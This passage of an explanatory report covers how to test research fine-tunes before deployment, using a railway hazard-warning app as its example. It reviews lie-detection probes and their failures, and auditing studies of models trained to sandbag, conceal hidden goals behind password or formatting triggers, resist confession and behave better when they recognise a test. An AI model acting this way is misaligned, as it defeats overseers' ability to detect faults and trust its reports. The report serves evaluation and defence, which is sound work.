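A probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on these sets, so probes can detect these lies. The standard probe's score of 0.13 means it usually rated the lies as more honest than the truth, perhaps because a false denial of dangerous knowledge resembles a well-behaved model's refusal. The 0.31 score is less reliable because some of the answers labelled as lies may not be lies. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), an AI checked another model's answers in the same benchmark set and disputed 34% of those labelled as lies. More complicated probes helped only in some cases.

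von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the surface cues behind such failures. They had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and treated any statement that contradicted the normal assistant's beliefs as a lie. (A role-played falsehood isn't a lie in the everyday sense, but it can mislead a user just as much.) Most earlier probes seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with scores between 0.86 and 0.94. However, all the false answers followed instructions to play a character and all the true ones followed the usual assistant instructions, so a probe could succeed by noticing the instructions.

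When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same character instructions, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. A third, trained on true and false answers to identical instructions, stayed at 0.90. In another test, they asked for sums in a particular format, such as square brackets, and paired a wrong answer in the right format with a right answer in the wrong format. Nearly all the earlier probes scored far below 0.5. They had learned to detect obedience, which usually accompanies honesty because developers train models to be both obedient and honest.

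Detectors can also do worse on lies that a model has learned in fine-tuning than on lies told under instruction. For the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. For a probe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on fine-tuned ones. For a new probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers "did you lie?", it fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues trained the detectors separately for each model, so moving a probe between models didn't cause these drops.

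The threshold was part of the problem. Goldowsky-Dill's probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so it tended to score lies above honest answers, but Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold using ordinary chat. Choosing a better threshold would require known lies from the suspect model, which an auditor usually doesn't have. The probe's released code also appears to set the threshold incorrectly. Correcting this reduced the share of lies caught in one of the original tests from 96% to 73%.

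An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. The judge would therefore probably do worse on a model that doesn't write down its intentions.

Cooney and colleagues also question earlier tests that used model organisms from auditing research, including AuditBench. A model fine-tuned to deny a behaviour may have no belief that contradicts the denial. If so, it isn't lying, and a detector is right not to flag it. The AuditBench team checked that their models behaved as intended, which is enough for an auditing benchmark but not for a test of lie detection. Researchers, like companies, can evidently use a fine-tuned research model outside its intended purpose without noticing.

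### What the successful detectors had in common

The detectors that transferred best usually had training data that separated the fault from what normally accompanies it. Pham and colleagues trained their classifier on the same harm in several formats. von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, so that following instructions conflicted with telling the truth. Their probe scored 0.98 on the role-playing test with identical instructions, which it had not been trained on. It also got perfect scores on their tests for individual cues, but they had designed the training data to remove those cues.

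Training on more kinds of lie also worked. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lie together, it did about as well on each kind as a probe trained only on that kind. They could also predict almost perfectly whether a probe would transfer to a new kind of lie by measuring how closely its weights matched those of a probe trained on that kind. But this requires labelled examples of the new lies, and anyone who has those can test the original probe on them directly.

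Size seems to matter less than training data. Pham and colleagues' classifier has only 0.6 billion weights, and larger versions did only slightly better. Kramár and colleagues found that design can matter a great deal for a specific problem such as length, but they still needed varied training data to handle other changes. Developers also can't remove a cue they haven't thought of. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for individual cues, yet scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character instructions. The probe was probably relying on some other cue that is still unidentified.

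By this standard, HarmThoughts-3B, which never trained on a trace rated safe, is a poor candidate for monitoring ordinary traffic.

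## What should a user test before deploying a research fine-tune?

Researchers usually test a fine-tune only for their own purpose, so anyone using it for something else has to do the rest of the testing. The six steps below start with the cheapest, because licence terms or a deliberately introduced fault can rule out a model before the user pays for any tests.

The HAG-Qwen model describes hazards in outdoor photographs for people with visual impairments. A railway company might, for example, want to use it to warn blind passengers about hazards inside stations.

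### Step 1: Identify the file, the base model and the licence

The company should get the files from the maker's own page if it can, and record the account, the version and a hash of each file. An owner can replace the files on a Hugging Face page without changing the model's name, and a test result applies only to the weights tested. The company should also look for a paper about the model, since for many model organisms the paper is the only document that explains the planted fault.

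An adapter's settings file names its base model. If somebody has merged the adapter into the base, the company can check which base it was by subtracting one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W − W₀

Here W is a matrix in the downloaded model and W₀ is the matching matrix in the supposed base. With the right base, the differences between them are usually small, and they are zero in any matrix that the fine-tuning didn't change. The matrices may not have the same shape if the base is wrong. Quantised copies are harder to check because rounding changes nearly every weight slightly.

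The same record should include the licences of the base model and the fine-tune, and any terms on the training data. Legal duties can add months of work, so the company should identify them before it starts.

### Step 2: Load it safely

A model file in the older pickle format, which comes from the programming language Python, can contain malicious commands that run as soon as a program opens it. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading such files securely, cites a security company's report of malware in a model on Hugging Face. The safetensors format is a better choice because it holds only numbers and short notes.

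Some models also come with their own code. Loading software usually asks for permission to run it, and the company should refuse until a programmer has read the code. The company should run its first tests on a computer with no internet access and no passenger data. These precautions don't make the model's answers safer, because a file that is safe to load can still contain a model that behaves badly.

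### Step 3: Write down the new use and how it differs

A one-page description of the deployment is usually enough. It should cover who will use the model, what they will give it, what happens when it is wrong, and every difference from the intended use. HAG-Qwen, for example, is intended for still photographs taken outdoors. The railway company's photographs would show crowds, artificial light, escalators and platform edges, and a missed platform edge could kill someone. Each difference listed is something to test.

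The company should also set its pass marks at this stage, because people who have seen the results are tempted to choose a mark the model passes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends approving the test plan before the model arrives. It also notes that the right measure depends on the purpose. An employer might care most about not missing strong candidates, or about filtering out weak ones. For the railway, a missed platform edge is far worse than a false warning, although passengers will stop listening after too many false warnings.

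The user also needs to divide the test material. The International Network suggests looking closely at two to five examples first, using 70–80% of the material to adjust prompts and settings, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final test. It describes adjusting and testing on the same material as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. A company that chose its prompt because it worked well on 50 photographs would learn very little from its score on those same 50.

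### Step 4: Compare the fine-tune with its base model

A user should give the fine-tuned model and its base model the same prompts, covering ordinary skills, refusals and the new task. Comparing the answers shows which problems came from the fine-tuning, including any side effects of narrow training, and which the base model already had. In its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends access to the unmodified model for much the same reason.

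The comparison may also show that the fine-tune isn't needed. If the base model describes station hazards just as well, the company should use the base, which many more people have tested.

The refusal prompts should cover many kinds of harm, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals in some categories but not others. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, since refusing these makes a model less useful but no safer. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because a score alone may not distinguish a refusal from a broken answer.

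Using the same prompts for both models also makes small differences easier to interpret. Suppose the base refuses 240 of 300 harmful requests and the fine-tune refuses 225. If b is the number of requests that only the base refused, and c is the number that only the fine-tune refused, McNemar's test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If refusals were equally likely to change in either direction, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. With b = 20 and c = 5, the result is 9, which is strong evidence of a real decline. With b = 60 and c = 45, the net loss is also 15 refusals, but the result is only 2.1. Taylor and colleagues used this test on 100 samples to confirm that their sandbagging models did better with the password.

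Many companies will have another AI model mark the answers. The International Network advises checking such a judge against human marks on a representative sample. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used had scored 81% on a measure of agreement with people that corrects for chance. That is good, but the judge's errors could still be larger than a small difference between two models.

An AI model can also read both sets of answers and list the differences, which may reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a more technical one on models with known faults. Both methods detected that a misaligned Qwen model gave harmful or risky advice. Neither detected the fault planted in a Gemma model, which was that it assumed its user was a woman. They found only that the model's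 answers had become shorter and less detailed and sometimes broke off or repeated themselves. Those findings would still be useful to a company worried about quality.

### Step 5: Repeat the tests with different settings

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and how much they vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. At zero, the software picks the most probable next token each time, while higher settings allow less probable ones. When Fraser and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, their fine-tuned Llama models complied with more unsafe requests on average, but their Mistral models showed no clear change. A safety test at zero could therefore underestimate how often a chatbot running at 0.7 complies with unsafe requests. Answers can still vary at zero, because the way a server groups requests can also affect them.

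The company should test the exact version that passengers will use, on the same host. According to the International Network, hosts can run the same model with different quantisation or limits on prompt length, and a mistake in the chat template can make a model worse without causing an obvious error. The company can check for such problems by first running a public test and seeing whether the score roughly matches the published one.

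Testing should also cover prompts with and without the default instructions, short and long, polite and rude, and in every language that passengers speak. If the training data is public, some prompts should resemble it, because a fault may appear only on such prompts. The trigger can be a small formatting detail. Taylor and colleagues describe a sandbagging model called Oak that does badly on hacking exercises when its tool descriptions have the usual four-space indentation, but much better when they have two spaces.

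Averaging a model's score over repeated answers can hide rare but serious failures. If the model misses a platform edge in one of five answers about the same photograph, its average is 80%, but the company should count the photograph as a failure.

### What a clean result means

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. If a model fails at a rate r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5%:

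(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Suppose HAG-Qwen warns of the platform edge in all of 300 test photographs. Its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. If passengers take 2,000 such photographs a day, that could mean 20 missed edges a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test photographs without a miss. In a test of n photographs, a single miss raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

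The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred photographs from one platform on a sunny afternoon are closer to one test than to 300. Asking about the same photograph ten times shows how consistent the model is, but it adds little information about other stations. NIST has published a statistical method that estimates how a model would do beyond the questions in a test. It separates the variation in the results by source and estimates how hard each question is. A small company could get much of the benefit by using more photographs and fewer repeats.

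### How many of a detector's alarms are true

With a detector, the user also needs to work out how many of the alarms will be true. Let p be the share of cases that are faulty, s the share of faulty cases that the detector flags, and f its false positive rate. Out of N cases, pN are faulty and (1 − p)N are not. The detector raises s·p·N true alarms and f·(1 − p)·N false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms removes N:

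share of alarms that are true = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Models using an introspection adapter claimed to be underperforming deliberately at rates of s = 33.0% and f = 15.8%. If 1% of 10,000 cases are faulty, a detector with these rates raises 33 true alarms and about 1,564 false ones, so about 2% of its alarms are true. If 10% are faulty, it raises 330 true alarms and 1,422 false ones, so about 19% are true. These figures are only illustrative, because the two rates come from many answers by a few models, and a user would need rates measured on separate cases.

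When faults are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are true much more than catching more faults does. If the same detector caught every faulty case but kept its false positive rate of 15.8%, only 6% of its alarms would be true when 1% of cases are faulty (p = 1%). If it caught 33% of faulty cases (s = 33%), its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.33% for half of its alarms to be true. Confirming a rate that low would take about 900 harmless cases with no false alarms, by the 3/n rule.

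For HarmThoughts-3B, which labels sentences in a model's reasoning, this means collecting harmless reasoning from the service where it will run. The user also needs to estimate p, which they can do by having people label a random sample of ordinary traffic. The sample should include cases the detector didn't flag, because the user can't learn what it misses by checking only the alarms. Even if the detector passes, people will still need to review its alarms, and the user can calculate how many from the formula.

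### Step 6: Start with limited use and a way back

Tests before release can't cover everything real users do, so the first real use should be small. At the railway, sighted staff could carry the app around a few stations and record its mistakes while nobody depends on it. Passengers could try it next, accompanied by staff. Running a new system alongside the existing one is slow, but it can reveal faults before they cause an accident.

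The company should keep a log of inputs, answers and model versions, as far as privacy law allows, and give passengers an easy way to report errors. It should also record how often staff overrule the model. NIST recommends tracking such overrides and setting specific criteria for switching a system off. For the railway, these could include any missed platform edge or a false warning rate above the limit set in step 3.

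Someone must have the authority to switch the model off without calling a meeting, and passengers need another source of help when that happens. Switching off is easiest when the fine-tune is an unmerged adapter, because removing it restores the base model. Falling back to the base model helps only if the company has tested it on the same task, which is another reason to do step 4 properly.

If the base model, adapter, host or default instructions change, the company needs to repeat steps 4 and 5. This may take only an afternoon if it kept its prompts and scoring program.

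### Comparison with official guidance

Most of these steps have a counterpart in official guidance:

| Step | Closest official advice |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the file | NIST: review model cards for models from third parties. International Network: record the model version, provider and settings |
| 2. Load it safely | NIST: test for supply-chain risks such as malware and poisoned data |
| 3. Write down the new use | NIST: reassess third-party models for uses that the first tests didn't cover |
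| 4. Compare with the base | NIST: verify that fine-tuning has not compromised safety and security controls |
| 5. Repeat with other settings | International Network: run several trials of each item and report the uncertainty |
| 6. Start with limited use | NIST: test in real conditions, monitor the system and set criteria for switching it off |

The NIST profile is voluntary and lists just over 200 suggested actions for organisations of every kind. Each organisation sets its own pass marks according to how much risk it will tolerate. A small company could easily spend its whole budget on the paperwork, so it makes sense to start with the few actions in the table. NIST also accepts that current pre-deployment tests may be inadequate or poorly matched to the conditions of use, which is a reason to have a trial period.

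The International Network's document gives more practical guidance on running tests, but it mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It leaves out deliberate attempts to break a model, tests of how likely it is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. A user of a research fine-tune needs all three. A model organism for flattery, for example, might pass every ability test because its makers changed how it treats people without changing what it knows.

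Two newer NIST drafts partly fill the gaps. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) is written partly for organisations that deploy AI, and says that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own goals. This is closer to what the railway company needs, because no public benchmark is likely to cover blind passengers on station platforms.

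### Hidden faults that tests can miss

The six steps are good at finding faults that appear in ordinary use, but much worse at finding faults that someone trained the model to hide.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, on the 56 AuditBench models. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Using only chat, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to bond with the user, because these appear in ordinary answers. It had more trouble finding behaviours that appear only in particular situations.

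The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many document openings for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format. Giving the investigator the same technique without the second AI didn't help, partly because the investigator never used it in two-thirds of those runs. The 58.0% rate is close to the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues reported for their introspection adapter, so the adapter's lead over simpler tools may be smaller than it appeared in their own comparison.

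How a model learned to hide its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. The hardest group learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then trained with rewards for concealment and penalties for confession. The tools' average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A user who downloads an unfamiliar model can't tell which group it resembles.

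Some runs failed even when the investigator, Haiku 4.5, had the evidence. It had summaries of one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during conversations, which was the planted behaviour, but classified this as flattery. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But the investigator also had information that a company checking an ordinary download lacks, namely that every model had something to find.

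The Llama replication of Anthropic's auditing game is a harder case, because asking a model like this about its goals is almost useless. After its final training, the model almost never confessed, even when Sheshadri and colleagues told the automated interrogator the secret or let it write the beginning of the model's answer.

The model's habits were still visible in its answers. It wrote that July has "31.0 days" and recommended documentaries in an explanation of photosynthesis. Someone comparing its answers with the base model's might notice these habits even if the model never admitted to them, but would find it much harder to work out that they all served to please a reward model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found one internal feature that became active when the model showed several of the habits. But the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical subjects in the original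 Llama model, and they don't know whether finding it would have led an auditor to the hidden goal.

In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues gave a blue team of three or four people five models, two of which hid their abilities. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and using deception probes, the team classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three harmless decoys, and the only model they recommended for deployment, Cedar, was one of the two hiding their abilities.

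Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Its password was a string of reserved tokens that nobody would type by accident. The deception probes did better than the transcripts and prompts, but the double negatives the red team had planted also triggered them.

The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and got two of the five right. They caught Cedar with the most successful method, fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer to a test question. Later analysis showed that this restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the harmless models, so a large improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on a different kind of task didn't work, and neither did training the model not to refuse.

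The railway company would have a big advantage over the blue team because it could do step 4. The blue team couldn't, since the rules barred it from working out which original models the five came from. Cedar comes from Llama 3.3 70B but performs like an 8-billion-weight model. Comparing it directly with Llama would have shown the drop immediately, but not whether Cedar was hiding its abilities or had lost them. For most companies that doesn't matter, since either is a good reason to reject the model.

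### Tools for finding hidden changes

Petri is a free tool from Anthropic for testing how a model behaves. An "auditor" model plays out scenarios with the model under test, simulating users and software tools, and a "judge" model scores the conversations for problems such as deception and flattery. Version 2.0 came with 181 starting scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). The scores are mainly useful for comparisons, because they depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke a given behaviour. A user should therefore run Petri on both the fine-tune and its base model, with the same scenarios, auditor and judge.

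Petri's standard scenarios can miss a narrow fault. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave summaries from the first version of Petri to their investigator, its success rate on AuditBench fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. The investigator became better at finding models that agree with users' mistakes but worse at finding a model that cares strongly about animal welfare. The summaries distracted it, and many of the scenarios were about high-stakes sabotage. The railway company would get more from Petri by writing its own scenarios about confused, hurried or lost passengers.

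A model may also behave better during a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri 2.0 more realistic, which led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models recognised the test. The new scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, so some models missed them. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that tests a model with its real default instructions and surrounding software. Petri 3.0 also works with Bloom, a tool for examining one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

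Other tools compare the models themselves, which is possible because the weights are public. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes one of the simpler methods, which runs the base model and the fine-tune on the same text and looks for tokens that are much more likely under the fine-tune. If a model has learned to favour one country, for example, words related to that country might become more likely in unrelated passages. In the paper's tests, the method detected hidden objectives significantly better than an earlier one, and it could separate two topics that a model had learned together.

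*LoRAcles*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces language models that read an adapter's weights directly and answer questions about them. The researchers trained adapters on small sets of documents, then trained the LoRAcles to answer questions about those documents from the adapters alone. There are versions for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, and they achieved the best results so far on AuditBench. However, their answers include made-up findings and cover only the most noticeable changes. A user should treat each answer as a suggestion for a new test in step 4, as with introspection adapters.

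Comparing two models on ordinary text may never set off a hidden trigger, so testing for one needs a different approach. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on a small amount of harmless text. This teaches the trusted model the suspect model's ordinary behaviour without exposing it to the hidden behaviour. A large gap between the two models' activity on a new prompt is then a warning sign, though it doesn't explain what is wrong. The gap also grows on prompts related to the trigger, so the tester has to get close to the right subject but doesn't have to guess the exact words.

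The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a further difficulty with tools that look inside a model. A feature found in a fine-tuned model may already have been in the base model, so users have to check whether the fine-tuning caused it. One solution is to train the analysis tool in stages, changing first the data and then the model, to separate their effects. This is a research project in itself, so a company without specialists will usually learn more from a week of careful testing on its own task.

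All these tools may also work better on model organisms than on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so a fault that developed gradually during broader training could be harder to find.

### Signs that a model should not be deployed

Some findings are serious enough to stop, whatever the other scores are:

- The company can't establish which base model the file came from, or the file works only with code that nobody has read. Without the base there is no proper comparison.
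- The model card, the name or a paper identifies it as a model organism. A clean test doesn't show that the fault has gone, particularly if the makers trained the model to conceal it.
- The fine-tune is no better than its base at the new task. Deploying it would add risk for nothing.
- The fine-tune refuses noticeably fewer harmful requests in a category that its users could plausibly ask about, and further training or filtering doesn't fix this.
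- Its results change sharply with spacing, default instructions or other details that shouldn't matter, and nobody can explain why.
- A detector would raise more alarms than the staff can check, or the company has no labelled cases from its own service with which to measure the error rates.
- An error could seriously hurt someone, and no person or other safeguard would catch it in time. The 3/n rule makes very low failure rates expensive to demonstrate, and a blind passenger walking towards a platform edge can't check the model's answer.
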